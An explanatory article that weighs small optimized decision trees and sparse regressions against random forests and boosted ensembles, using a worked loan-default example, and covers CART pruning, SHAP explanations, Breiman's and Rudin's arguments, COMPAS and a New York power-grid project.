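# Small optimized decision trees and sparse regressions as transparent alternatives to ensembles

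## Trees, ensembles and sparse models

A decision tree reaches a prediction through a sequence of questions about a case. Each question is a *split*, each end point that gives a prediction is a *leaf*, and the *depth* of the tree is the largest number of questions on any path from the top to a leaf. Morgan and Sonquist published the first regression tree algorithm in 1963 (Loh 2014, *Fifty Years of Classification and Regression Trees*). A tree with few leaves fits on one page, and a person can check all of it. Since the 1990s statisticians have also combined many trees, often hundreds, into an *ensemble*, which usually predicts better but is too large for anyone to read through. A regression that uses only a handful of variables is about as easy to check as a small tree. Newer search methods can find the best small tree or regression for a dataset, whereas older ones found only a reasonably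 good one. This has reopened the question of when an ensemble is needed.

### One applicant, one tree, one forest

A hypothetical bank has records of 1,000 past loans, 200 of which ended in default, and 20 facts about each borrower. A decision tree of depth two for this bank first splits borrowers by whether debt payments take more than 40% of their income. It then splits those above 40% by whether they missed a payment in the past two years, and the rest by whether they have held their current job for less than six months.

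| Debt payments over 40% of income? | Second question | Past loans | Defaults | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Missed a payment: yes | 120 | 84 | Default |
| Yes | Missed a payment: no | 180 | 36 | Repay |
| No | Job under six months: yes | 100 | 56 | Default |
| No | Job under six months: no | 600 | 24 | Repay |

An applicant spends 45% of her income on debt and missed one payment last spring. Those two answers put her in the leaf in the top row, and the bank refuses the loan. She can see that it did so because 84 of the 120 earlier borrowers in that leaf defaulted, and that she would have got the loan without the missed payment. If the bank's record of that payment is wrong, she knows what to dispute. A manager can read the other three leaves in a minute and may well ask whether six months is a sensible cut-off for a job.

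Now suppose the bank uses a forest of 500 deep trees. Each tree might apply a dozen tests to the same applicant. One tree starts with her income and another with the age of her oldest account, and the forest tests her debt payments repeatedly at slightly different thresholds. After about 6,000 tests, 310 trees predict default and 190 predict repayment, and the bank refuses the loan. Anyone with the file and enough time could redo the arithmetic, but the reason for the refusal is spread over 500 paths, and the bank could not state it exactly in a sentence of a letter. The bank would have to rely on a *post-hoc explanation*, an account of the prediction that a separate method produces afterwards.

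### How CART grows a tree

The standard way to build a single tree is CART (Classification and Regression Trees), which Leo Breiman and three co-authors published in 1984. It is a greedy method: it fixes one split at a time, without regard to the splits that will follow. scikit-learn's *Decision Trees*, the manual page of a widely used Python library, sets out the steps. The algorithm tries every variable and every threshold at the top of the tree. Each candidate divides the training cases into two groups, and the algorithm scores each group by its impurity, commonly the Gini index,

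$$H = \sum_k p_k (1 - p_k),$$

where $p_k$ is the share of the group with outcome $k$. The index is zero when every case in the group has the same outcome and, with two outcomes, peaks at 0.5 for an even mix. The candidate with the lowest average impurity, weighted by group size, becomes the split. The algorithm then repeats the search inside each of the two groups.

In the loan data, the Gini index starts at 0.32 because 20% of borrowers defaulted. The debt question separates a group of 300 with 40% defaults from a group of 700 with about 11%, and the weighted index falls to 0.286. Most borrowers in both groups repaid, so the best prediction for everyone is still "repay", which gives 200 errors both before and after the split. A method that counted errors would therefore measure no improvement. Errors fall to 140 only after the second round of questions. Van der Linden, Vos and colleagues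 (2024), in *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?*, point out that greedy methods are confined to strictly concave measures such as entropy, which is closely related to the Gini index, while a search over whole trees can minimize the number of errors directly.

Greedy growth is fast because it takes little more than sorting the data, but van der Linden and colleagues note that in theory it can produce a tree arbitrarily larger than the best one. Loh explains that a variable with many distinct values offers many thresholds, so the search is more likely to pick it by chance, even when it is unrelated to the outcome. The top question in a greedy tree may therefore not be the most important fact about a borrower.

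### Overfitting, tuning and pruning

If the algorithm keeps splitting, it ends with leaves that hold one or two loans each. Such a tree makes almost no mistakes on the 1,000 loans, but many of its leaves reflect coincidences that will not recur, such as a borrower with a particular income happening to lose a job. This is called *overfitting*. The model fits the noise in its data along with the pattern, and does worse on new cases than on old ones.

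To guard against overfitting, analysts usually divide the data. They fit models on *training data*, compare settings on *validation data*, and keep *test data* aside until every choice is final. If they compare forty settings, the best validation score is probably due partly to chance, so they need separate test data to check the chosen model. *Out-of-sample accuracy* is the share of correct predictions on data that played no part in building the model. When data are scarce, analysts use *cross-validation*, in which they split the data into, say, ten parts, fit the model on nine, measure its error on the tenth, and repeat until each part has been held out once.

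*Tuning* is the search for good settings, and for a single tree the most important setting is its size. One way to limit size is to stop growing the tree early. Google's *Overfitting and pruning*, a page from its teaching material, suggests a maximum depth, such as 10, or a minimum number of examples in each leaf. CART instead grows a tree that is too large and then cuts it back. *Regression and Classification Trees*, a set of online course notes, explains that a split that achieves little may lead to a later one that achieves a lot. The debt question in the loan tree is such a split, and a rule that stopped as soon as the errors failed to fall would have stopped at the top of that tree.

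To decide what to cut, CART charges a price $\alpha$ for every leaf and looks for the pruned tree with the lowest total cost

$$R_\alpha(T) = R(T) + \alpha\,|T|,$$

where $R(T)$ is the share of training cases that tree $T$ gets wrong and $|T|$ is its number of leaves. For each split, the algorithm works out how many extra errors per leaf saved would follow from collapsing everything below it, and it removes the split where this figure is lowest, the "weakest link". In the loan tree that is the question about the current job. Without it, the bank would approve everyone with moderate debts and make 80 errors among those 700 loans instead of 68, which is 12 more per thousand for one leaf fewer. So the question goes once $\alpha$ passes 0.012. Of the two questions that remain, the missed payment saves 48 errors, but only in company with the debt question, and the pair costs two leaves. At $\alpha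 = 0.024$ both go together, and the tree shrinks to a single leaf that approves everybody.

CART then chooses the complexity penalty by cross-validation, using ten folds by default, according to *Classification and regression trees* (2011). Loh credits this grow-then-prune procedure with solving the overfitting and underfitting of the earliest tree programs, though it requires more computation.

Pruning can shorten the tree that a greedy search has built, but it cannot find a different one. An *optimal tree* is the best of all possible trees by the chosen training objective, given a size limit or a penalty per leaf. It needs tuning just as much as a greedy tree, because it is optimal only on the training data, where a larger tree never does worse, so its size still has to be chosen using other data. In experiments on 109 real datasets, van der Linden and colleagues found that tuning was essential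 for optimal trees trained for accuracy, although the choice of tuning method mattered little in most cases.

### How forests and boosting combine trees

Small variations in the data can produce a completely different decision tree, according to the scikit-learn manual, and random forests make use of this instability. In *Random Forests*, Breiman (2001) grows each tree on a fresh sample of the training cases, drawn with replacement, so some loans appear several times and about a third do not appear at all. Each split may use only a small random group of variables, and the trees are grown to full size without pruning. With the bank's 20 variables, one of Breiman's two settings would allow five at each split. Each tree casts one vote on a new case, and the outcome with the most votes becomes the prediction. The loans left out of a tree's sample are used to test that tree.

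Each tree overfits in its own way, and the vote cancels much of the error provided the trees do not all make the same mistakes. Breiman puts this into a bound: the forest's error rate on new cases is at most

$$\frac{\bar\rho\,(1 - s^2)}{s^2},$$

where $s$, the strength, measures how far votes for the right answer outnumber votes for the leading wrong one on average, and $\bar\rho$ is the average correlation between trees. Restricting the variables at each split lowers the correlation, and the art is to do so without losing much strength. Breiman expected the bound to be loose and valued it as a guide. He also proved that the error settles towards a limit as trees are added, so a forest does not overfit merely by growing larger. On a standard set of 1,000 German credit cases, his forests of 100 trees were wrong 24.4% of the time and their individual trees 33.3%. That gap shows what voting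 adds. It overstates the advantage over a good single tree, because the individual trees were unpruned and had only a random choice of variables at each split.

Boosting builds its trees in sequence. Friedman (2001), in *Greedy Function Approximation*, starts from a constant prediction, computes the residuals (the gaps between actual and predicted values), fits a small tree to them, adds it to the model, and repeats. Suppose the bank codes default as 1 and repayment as 0 and boosts with squared error. The starting prediction is 0.20 for everybody. In the leaf where 70% defaulted, the average residual is 0.50. Adding the full 0.50 would risk overfitting, so a *shrinkage* factor, say 0.1, scales it down, and the prediction for our applicant rises to 0.25. The next tree is fitted to the new residuals, which average 0.45 in her leaf, and the process continues for hundreds of rounds. Chen and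 Guestrin (2016), in *XGBoost*, describe a very popular version in which the final prediction is the sum of one leaf score from each tree and the training objective penalizes the number of leaves and the size of their scores. XGBoost still grows each tree greedily. A boosted tree also means little by itself, because it only corrects the sum of the trees before it.

### A sparse regression, and yes-or-no choices

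A *sparse* model has few parts. For a tree that means few leaves, and for a regression it means few variables with non-zero weight. The bank might predict

chance of default (%) = 2 + 0.4 × (debt payments as % of income) + 25 × (missed payments).

For the applicant, this gives 2 + 18 + 25 = 45%. She can ignore the other 18 variables because their weights are zero. The lasso, the best-known method for sparse regression, penalizes the total size of the weights, which pushes many of them to exactly zero.

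A computer can also search directly for the best regression on two variables. With 20 candidate variables, there are only 190 pairs, so it can try them all. But there are more than $10^{23}$ ways to choose ten variables out of 1,000. *Mixed-integer optimization* represents each variable's inclusion with an unknown that must be 1 (in the model) or 0 (out), and limits how many may be 1. A good solver can rule out huge batches of combinations without trying each one. If it finishes, it supplies a *certificate of optimality*, a proof that no better solution to the stated problem exists. Building a decision tree also involves yes-or-no choices, such as whether the top split uses debt, so the same method works for trees, as do several other search methods.

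### Three senses of transparency

In 2001 Breiman called the random forest a "black box" whose mechanism many users would need to understand. In the same year, Friedman's abstract called boosted trees "interpretable", and the paper offered tools for interpreting them. Both were describing sums or votes of many trees, so "interpretable" clearly had more than one meaning. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) separated these meanings, first distinguishing post-hoc explanation from transparency and then dividing transparency into three kinds.

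*Simulatability* means that a person can work through every calculation in the model, from inputs to prediction, in reasonable time. The loan tree has this property, unlike the forest. *Decomposability* means that each input, weight and split has an intuitive meaning. Every split in the forest might pass this test even though the forest as a whole is not simulatable. Even in a simple regression, the meaning of a weight can depend on which other inputs are included. In Lipton's example, the link between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age or infancy. *Algorithmic transparency* means that we understand how the training procedure behaves and can, for instance, prove that it reaches a unique solution, as with linear models. A certificate of optimality gives some of this assurance for a tree, though it does not rule out a second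 tree that is just as good.

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a survey of the field, treats the three properties as nested, so that any simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. That seems too simple, because people can simulate a model whose parts they don't understand. If "debt payments" in the loan tree were renamed "V17", anybody could still work out the prediction by hand without knowing what the question meant.

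Lipton also denies that trees are inherently interpretable, since a deep enough tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. Simulatability may refer to the size of the whole model or to the work needed for a single prediction. *Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching* (2025) notes that a tree of depth $d$ has at most $2^d - 1$ questions, and caps its own trees at depth six. At that depth, a decision about one applicant uses at most six questions, while an auditor checking the whole tree may have to review 63.

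Researchers seldom measure either kind of understanding directly and instead rely on the size of the model. Van der Linden and colleagues use the number of leaves as a proxy for interpretability, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) limits the depth of its ordinary trees to keep them simulatable. A leaf count is convenient because a solver can minimize it, unlike a reader's confusion. But it remains an assumption that fewer leaves mean better understanding, and it is easy to reduce the count without making the model easier to read. On one dataset, *Literati* (2026) reports trees with only 20 leaves that match the training accuracy of an ordinary 40-leaf tree, but it allows each split a more complicated function than a single threshold. A leaf count can't show whether 20 leaves with complicated splits are easier to follow than 40 with simple ones. In *Decision Trees with Short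 Explainable Rules*, Souza, Cicalese and colleagues propose a different measure, based on how few attributes are needed to explain a classification. By that measure, a long path that tests income repeatedly could count as simple.

### What the two sides disagree about

Few people dispute how these models work, but they disagree about whether the bank loses anything important by replacing the forest with the four-leaf tree, and whether it gains what it hopes to. The bank might lose several points of accuracy, or almost none if a solver can find the best small tree and that tree also does well on new borrowers. Even then, another tree may be almost as accurate but use different questions and lead the bank to refuse different people, so the clear reason our applicant received depends partly on which tree the bank happened to pick. All of this matters only if loan officers and applicants understand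 a small tree better, and catch its mistakes more often, than they would with a forest and a post-hoc explanation.

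## The case for ensembles

### Accuracy as information

Some defenders of ensembles dispute that a readable model is more informative. Breiman argued in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001) that a model that predicts better is a better guide to how the world works, even if nobody can follow its calculations. Statisticians in the first culture assume that a fairly simple formula plus noise produced their data, estimate the formula's weights and draw conclusions from them. Those in the second treat the process that produced the data as unknown, look for any algorithm that predicts well, and judge it by its errors on new cases. Breiman guessed that 98% of statisticians belonged to the first.

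His own sympathies came from thirteen years of consulting. One project in the 1970s used large linear regressions on more than 450 weather variables to try to predict dangerous ozone levels in Los Angeles 12 hours ahead. It failed because the final model raised too many false alarms.

Breiman treated any model as an imitation of nature. The weights in a regression describe the regression, and conclusions drawn from them apply to nature only if the imitation is good. The obvious check is to compare the model's predictions for new cases with the actual outcomes. If it predicts badly, its weights may be clear but wrong. "The goal is not interpretability, but accurate information," he wrote. He gave single trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. Forests, which had beaten single trees on all ten of his test datasets, got an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction.

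Breiman's main example concerns 155 hepatitis patients, each described by 19 variables. Of these patients, 32 died, so predicting survival for everybody gives an error rate of 20.6%. Logistic regression, the standard readable model in medicine, was wrong about 17.4% of new patients, and a random forest about 12.3%. The regression would also have led a doctor who trusted it to study the wrong variables. It gave its largest standardized weights to variables 7 and 11, but a regression on those two alone had an error rate of 22.9%, worse than predicting survival for everybody. To see which variables the forest relied on, Breiman shuffled the values of one variable at a time and measured how much the errors rose. They rose most for variables 12 and 17. A forest using either one alone had an error rate of 14.3%, and using both did not help because they are highly correlated.

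The same example also lends some support to simpler models. A logistic regression on variable 12 alone was wrong 15.7% of the time, which is better than the regression on all 19 variables and 3.4 percentage points worse than the full forest, a difference of about five patients in 155. The true error rate may be slightly higher, since Breiman picked the variable using the same patients. Still, the forest was most useful here for finding the variable, and the regression on that variable then achieved more than half of the forest's improvement over the baseline.

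Two statisticians objected in the discussion printed with the paper. D. R. Cox pointed out that people often want predictions for conditions unlike those in the data, such as how cutting medical X-rays by 10% would affect cancer rates, and that these predictions require some understanding of the underlying process. Breiman agreed that a simple model combined with subject knowledge is reasonable in such cases. Brad Efron wrote that the whole point of science is to open black boxes. Breiman replied that physics had moved from simple equations to very difficult ones, and that physicists accept this and extract what information they can.

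Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice (2020), a blog on causal inference, makes the more damaging objection that an opaque model describes the prediction process the analyst chose and leaves no room for a causal reading. The hepatitis forest shows that variables 12 and 17 help predict survival, but it can't show whether changing either of them would save anyone. Neither can the regression without further assumptions. Breiman's argument is therefore sound for identifying which variables help to predict, but much weaker for deciding what to do about them.

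### Why averaging helps

Suppose the bank could collect many different sets of 1,000 past loans and grow one deep tree on each. The trees' predictions for a single applicant would scatter around their average. Call the variance of that scatter $\sigma^2$. If an ensemble averages $B$ such trees and any two of them have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the average is

$$\frac{1}{B^2}\left[B\sigma^2 + B(B-1)\rho\sigma^2\right] = \rho\sigma^2 + \frac{(1-\rho)\sigma^2}{B}.$$

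With a variance of $\sigma^2 = 1$ per tree, a correlation of $\rho = 0.3$ between trees and $B = 100$ trees, the variance of the average is 0.3 + 0.007 = 0.307, against 1 for one tree. If the trees were uncorrelated, it would be 0.01. Going from 100 trees to 500 lowers it only to 0.3014, because extra trees shrink only the second term. The first term is a floor, and O'Connell (2026), in *Random Forests as Statistical Procedures*, proves that it is above zero under minimal conditions. The floor remains even when the trees share no training cases, because trees grown independently still end up with similar rules.

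Random forests lower the floor by restricting the variables available at each split. *The Elements of Statistical Learning* (Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman, 2009) puts the typical correlation between trees grown on resampled data at 0.05 or lower, which would give a variance of about 0.06 in the example above.

When variance falls from 1 to 0.307, expected squared error falls by a smaller proportion, because it also includes squared bias (the error that remains in the average prediction over many training sets) and noise that no model can predict. Averaging many similar trees leaves the bias unchanged. If squared bias is 0.5 and noise is 2, total error falls from 3.5 to 2.807, or by a fifth. As with Breiman's credit data, the comparison is with one of the forest's own deep trees, so the formula does not show how far a forest would beat a small pruned tree, which usually has less variance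 and more bias.

Forests can reduce bias as well as variance, although the textbook account credits only the reduction in variance. Liu and Mazumder (2024), in *Randomization Can Reduce Both Bias and Variance*, simulated an outcome that rises steadily with one variable and drops sharply in a narrow band of a second, which contains about 5% of cases. A tree needs two successive splits to isolate the band, and the first achieves little by itself, so greedy trees tend to miss it. A forest sometimes withholds the first variable, so the tree has to try the second. The forest's test error was 0.029, against 0.046 for an ensemble whose trees could use every variable at each split. This large gain comes from correcting a fault of greedy growth, which a search over whole trees might also correct in a single tree.

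The benefit of restricting the variables available at each split also depends on the data. In simulations from *When do Random Forests work?* (Revelas, Boldea and Werker, 2025), the restriction almost always lowered variance and raised bias. It tended to improve predictions when the variables were correlated, as they often are in practice, and to worsen them when many of the variables were irrelevant.

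### Explaining a forest's decision with SHAP

None of this gives a reason to the applicant whom 310 of the bank's 500 trees voted to refuse. The bank needs a post-hoc explanation for that, and one widely used tool is SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017. SHAP adapts a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. The players are the variables, and the payoff is the gap between the applicant's score and the average score.

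The score here is the share of trees that vote "default", which is 62% for the applicant. To keep the arithmetic short, this example assumes that the average score over all borrowers is 20% and that only her debts and her missed payment matter. SHAP starts from the 20% average, before using any facts about her. It then fixes her debts at 45% of income, fills in the missed-payment variable from other borrowers' records, runs these composite cases through the forest and averages the scores. This might give 38%. Fixing only the missed payment might give 32%, and fixing both gives her actual 62%. How much each fact adds depends on which is fixed first, so SHAP averages each fact's contribution over both orders.

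| Order | Debts add | Missed payment adds |
|---|---|---|
| Debts first | 38 − 20 = 18 | 62 − 38 = 24 |
| Missed payment first | 62 − 32 = 30 | 32 − 20 = 12 |
| Average (SHAP value) | 24 | 18 |

The bank can now tell her that her debts added 24 points and the missed payment 18, which together make up the 42 points between her score and the average. With $p$ variables, the value for variable $j$ is

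$$\phi_j = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(p-|S|-1)!}{p!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\bigr],$$

where $S$ runs over every set of variables that excludes $j$, and $v(S)$ is the average prediction with only the variables in $S$ fixed. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly those variables come before $j$. Twenty variables have more than $10^{18}$ orders but only about a million subsets, and a faster algorithm for trees avoids listing even those.

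The explanation is much shorter than 500 paths, but it does not show that 12 of the 42 points in this example arise only because the applicant has both high debts and a missed payment. SHAP gives half of those 12 points to each variable. The four-leaf tree does show the combination, since it splits on missed payments only when debts are high. The exact total also offers little reassurance, because 40 and 2 would also add up to 42. Critics further argue that such explanations can misdescribe the model altogether.

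### How much of the model an explanation conveys

In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (September 2026) measured what explanations leave out about a model. They reason that if an explanation describes the model, someone who has only the explanation should be able to predict what the model will do. For SHAP, they compute values for many training cases, plot each variable's SHAP values against the variable itself, and average within 20 bins to get one curve per variable. To predict a new case, they read a number off each curve and add the numbers. They fit only a constant, so that a second model can't fill gaps in the explanation.

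They treat three other methods in much the same way. Partial dependence plots show how the average prediction changes with one variable. Accumulated local effects do something similar but compare only nearby values. LIME fits a simple linear model around each case.

The study covers 13 real datasets, with 270 to 8,192 cases and 5 to 57 variables, on subjects such as heart disease, spam and wine quality. It also includes nine synthetic designs in which the true relationships are known. The black boxes are random forests, boosted trees, neural networks and support vector machines that separate two classes with a curved boundary. Selbæk and Hammer tuned each by cross-validation and repeated everything on 20 random splits of each dataset, keeping a quarter of the cases for testing. The SHAP curves reproduced about 80% of the variation in the black boxes' predictions, while scrambled curves, used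 as a check, did worse than a constant guess.

They then scored everything against the real outcomes using AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

| Predictor | AUC |
|---|---|
| Black box (average of four kinds) | 0.917 |
| Additive model | 0.900 |
| Rebuilt from SHAP | 0.895 |
| Rebuilt from partial dependence | 0.890 |
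| Linear model | 0.883 |
| Rebuilt from accumulated local effects | 0.870 |
| Rebuilt from LIME | 0.845 |

The additive model is a sum of smooth curves, one per variable, that a person can plot and read. It ranks 17 more pairs in every thousand wrongly than the black box does. The SHAP curves show almost as much about the outcome as the additive model does. Selbæk and Hammer conclude that an accurate black box with explanations performs well, because the user keeps the accuracy and loses little of what the additive model would have shown. They add that their numbers cannot be used to settle questions such as whether a person can contest a decision.

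That conclusion leaves out a difference in what the bank can read. With the additive model, the bank can read exactly what it acts on, while with the black box it reads a description that scores 0.895 and acts on a model that scores 0.917. Selbæk and Hammer attribute the gap to interactions, where the effect of one variable depends on another. A sum of curves cannot express interactions, so these explanations leave out most of what makes the black box more accurate.

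They also prove that partial dependence curves add up to the best possible additive summary when the variables are independent. For correlated variables, they estimate a loss of 1–2% of the fit at typical correlations, based on synthetic data with a correlation of 0.3. The loss appears larger in their real data, where fitting weights to the partial dependence curves raised the share of variation the curves reproduced from 0.702 to 0.805.

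The headline comparison is narrower than it looks. It uses AUC, which applies only to yes-or-no outcomes, so it can cover only eight of the 13 datasets. The 0.917 is an average over four kinds of model, only two of which are ensembles, and it is compared with the score of an additive model without interactions, not a small tree. The study excluded a well-known credit dataset because most of its columns were yes-or-no variables, which suit this test badly, but lenders hold plenty of such data. The study also measures only how much information an explanation contains, so an explanation spread over forty variables could score well and still be useless to a loan officer.

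### When a small gain is worth more than readability

In medicine, a less accurate model may miss a disease that a better one would catch. Suppose a hospital screens 100,000 people, 1,000 of whom are ill. If an ensemble detects 92% of the ill patients and a small tree detects 90%, with equally many false alarms, the ensemble finds 20 more patients. A hospital that chose the tree because it fits on one page would find it hard to justify that choice to those 20 people.

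The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine has never required such explanations for its other tools. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. Plausible explanations have also misled them. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing more tissue would prevent breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed that they were wrong. *"Just" Accuracy?* (2022), an article on the allocation of medical resources, summarizes London's position as putting accuracy first, provided empirical evidence supports it. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (2024) adds that clinicians seem less able to spot and correct major errors when they use models that highlight explainability.

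London's argument depends on testing, and test results from one place may not hold in another. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025) sets out the rebuttal that a drug's effect often carries over from a trial to ordinary practice, while a model can do much worse at another hospital in the same city. A two-point advantage could easily disappear at the new hospital, so the hospital has to test the model on its own patients and keep testing as they change.

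The hospital must also use the model only for the question on which it was accurate. In a well-known case, a neural network rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than others. The prediction was right because hospitals sent those patients straight to intensive care, but using it to decide who could safely go home would have been dangerous. London's answer, to restrict a model to the task on which it proved accurate, works if somebody notices that the two tasks differ, which is easier when people can see how the model uses asthma.

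Accuracy is a weaker defence of an ensemble when the model decides who gets something scarce. If two patients need one bed, the patient who is refused can reasonably ask why, and the model's good average record doesn't explain that decision. *"Just" Accuracy?* argues that procedural fairness demands explainability in such decisions. A refused loan applicant has a similar complaint.

Finally, the ensemble's advantage has to remain after the people using the model have corrected the mistakes they notice. Suppose an ensemble makes 80 mistakes per 1,000 patients and a small tree makes 100. If doctors catch 25 of the tree's mistakes because they can read it, but only three of the ensemble's, then 75 mistakes remain with the tree and 77 with the ensemble.

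## The case for one small model

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues that an ensemble with a post-hoc explanation is the wrong tool for helping decide who goes to prison or gets treatment. Dimitris Bertsimas and Jack Dunn, optimization researchers at MIT, turned to small trees for a different reason. They thought single trees had a poor reputation because the standard methods built them badly.

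### Rudin's argument

Rudin's paper has three premises and a conclusion.

1. If an explanation agreed perfectly with the model, it would be the model, and nobody would need the black box.
2. If an explanation sometimes disagrees with the model, it misleads people, because they cannot tell when to trust it.
3. For most high-stakes problems, somebody who tries can build an interpretable model that is as accurate as the black box.
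4. High-stakes decisions should therefore use the interpretable model.

Premise 1 is true of explanations that are both complete and short. If a four-line rule matched the bank's forest on every applicant, the bank could use the rule instead. A printout of all 500 trees also matches the forest perfectly, but it is too long to be useful. Many other explanations are not meant to copy the model. The SHAP values for our applicant, for example, correctly answer a narrow question about averages. Rudin's statement that "explanations must be wrong" is therefore too strong, since an explanation can be right and still leave out most of what the forest does. She comes close to granting this when she describes many so-called explanations as useful summary statistics and asks people to call them that.

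For premise 2, Rudin imagines an explanation that agrees with the original model 90% of the time. Suppose the bank fits a small tree to imitate its forest, and the two agree on 900 of 1,000 applicants. The bank can easily find the other 100 by comparing the two predictions for each applicant. It is harder to detect cases among the 900 where the small tree may reach the same decision for a different reason.

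Rudin thinks this happened with COMPAS, a score that many American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores. Race still mattered in that model after they controlled for age and criminal record, so they accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear. If so, a linear model would fit the scores badly, and race could account for part of the error because it is correlated with age and criminal record. Outsiders cannot settle the question because the formula is a trade secret.

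COMPAS is stronger evidence against secrecy than against ensembles. Rudin notes that experts designed it without machine learning and that it would probably be interpretable if the company published it. By contrast, nobody would be able to read the bank's forest even if the bank published it.

### What partial explanations are good for

An incomplete explanation may still be enough to expose a fault. One neural network that read chest X-rays had picked up on the word "portable" in the images, which showed what equipment the hospital had used, not the condition of the patient's lungs. Rudin accepts that even an explanation of a black box would have revealed this. But ruling out other faults takes a much fuller view of the model.

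Partial explanations can also help a rejected applicant. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data* describes methods that estimate how much each variable contributed to a refusal, or how far the applicant's details would have to change to reverse it. The second kind of explanation is called counterfactual, and a typical example is "with $1,000 less debt, you would have qualified". Rudin objects that the smallest change may not be the easiest for the applicant, and the bank rarely knows which change would be.

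The four-leaf tree avoids this problem because it shows every route to approval. Our applicant can wait until her missed payment is more than two years old, or she can reduce her debts to 40% of her income, provided she has been in her job for six months. A forest has far too many routes to list, but the bank could still give her two or three, which would be much better than a bare refusal.

Some researchers use both kinds of model for different purposes. *Predictability and stability testing to assess clinical decision instrument performance for children*, a study of decision rules for children with torso injuries, uses a post-hoc measure to check which variables matter consistently. It limits the rules to fewer than ten steps so that doctors can assess them in real time. It also argues that post-hoc measures are no substitute for an interpretable model.

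### Whether an equally accurate model exists

Rudin's evidence for premise 3 comes mainly from tables of meaningful variables, such as age or number of past loans. On such data, she writes, forests and boosted trees often do no better than much simpler models once analysts have prepared the variables properly. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest in which entrants were asked to build a black box for predicting default and then explain it. Rudin and her colleagues instead submitted an interpretable model, which won a prize, and she reports that the black boxes were no more accurate. She has also worked on a theory of why simple models tend to do well on noisy data.

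She also distrusts many published comparisons. Reviewers often reject papers that report little or no improvement, so researchers have a reason to tune their own method more carefully than the methods they compare it with. This makes the differences between methods look larger than they are.

But the prize-winning model was an additive model, not a small tree. Rudin also counts point scores and even some neural networks as interpretable, so the bank could accept her whole argument and still reject the four-leaf tree. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) denies that interpretability generally reduces accuracy but concedes that sparsity almost always does, particularly in extremely small models.

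Rudin says she has never met a high-stakes problem that required a black box. That is one expert's experience, and a less skilled analyst might fail to find the models she would have found. If no readable model could close the two-point gap between the small tree and the ensemble in the hospital's screening programme, premise 3 would fail, and the hospital could not use the rest of the argument to choose between them.

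The argument is much stronger as a demand that people try an interpretable model. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which Rudin co-wrote, says that most people who use machine learning never attempt one. She has suggested that governments ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. Her weaker proposal would require any organization that introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same problem. The hospital would then at least know that it was giving up two points of accuracy for readability, and could decide whether that was too much.

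### Finding and correcting mistakes

A small model also has practical advantages. COMPAS uses more than 130 inputs, and people type them in. If 1% of entries are wrong, Rudin points out, more than half of all forms will contain a mistake. With independent errors, the share is

$$1 - 0.99^{130} \approx 0.73.$$

For a model with five inputs, it is about 5%. In the lecture *Optimization of Optimal Sparse Decision Trees*, Rudin gave the example of Glenn Rodriguez, who was denied parole because his COMPAS score was miscalculated.

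This advantage comes from having few inputs, and a forest restricted to five variables would share it. Each mistake may also matter more in a small tree, where a false record of one missed payment changes our applicant's result from approval to refusal. The tree helps more after a mistake, because she knows which record to dispute and can work out the corrected decision herself. The paper *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* argues that people need the rationale for a decision to challenge it, and the path through the tree shows her that rationale.

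Some models are short enough to memorize. Rudin's team developed 2HELPS2B, a score that helps doctors assess seizure risk in critically ill patients. Doctors can remember how to calculate it just by knowing its name, according to AIhub's *#AAAI2022 invited talk* (2022).

Mistakes in the code are easier to spot too. If a programmer accidentally reversed the answers about job length, the loan tree would refuse people who had held their jobs for years, and any loan officer reading it would ask why. Readers can also see what a model leaves out. COMPAS ignores how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this. A judge who could read the formula would know to consider that seriousness separately. Rudin, Chen and colleagues add that reading a model may make people trust it less, which is useful if the model is bad.

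### The New York power grid

Rudin came to these views through a project on New York's power grid. In 2004, Columbia University began working with the utility Con Edison to predict grid failures, including manhole fires and explosions. The data included barely intelligible dispatchers' notes and cable records from the 1880s. In *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (Scallan, 2026), Rudin said she first tried a black box and "it was a disaster", because she ended up suggesting repairs that made no sense. She then switched to very simple models and showed them to the engineers, who helped her find faults in the models and the data. She said accuracy then rose far above what the black boxes had achieved.

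The simple models' large gains came from reading the results, correcting the data and false assumptions, and running the models again. The form of the models does not explain the gains, since Rudin reports in her 2018 paper that the algorithms differed by at most 1% in predictive performance when they all used the same fixed data.

Rudin, Waltz and colleagues (2012) give the same explanation in an earlier account of the project, *Machine Learning for the New York City Power Grid*. They found that changing the technique often added little accuracy compared with the other steps. They mostly used weighted sums of variables, not trees, and chose variables that meant something to the engineers. They also built a "report card" that showed why the model had given a manhole its rank. Before the report card, a case study of a single manhole took days and was still incomplete.

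They tested the ranking on 27,212 manholes in the Bronx, using events from 2009 that the model had not been trained on. The 10% ranked most at risk included eight of the 18 manholes that had a serious event, whereas a random 10% would include about two. Eighteen is a small sample, but many of Con Edison's engineers had doubted that anyone could predict these events at all.

The project shows the value of a readable model for repairing data, but it is less clear that the readable model also has to make the final predictions. A forest trained on the corrected data might have done as well or slightly better, and Con Edison could have used simple models to find faults in the data and an ensemble to rank the manholes. Even according to the 2012 paper, specialized algorithms may gain a substantial advantage as data collection becomes more automated and the data need less processing.

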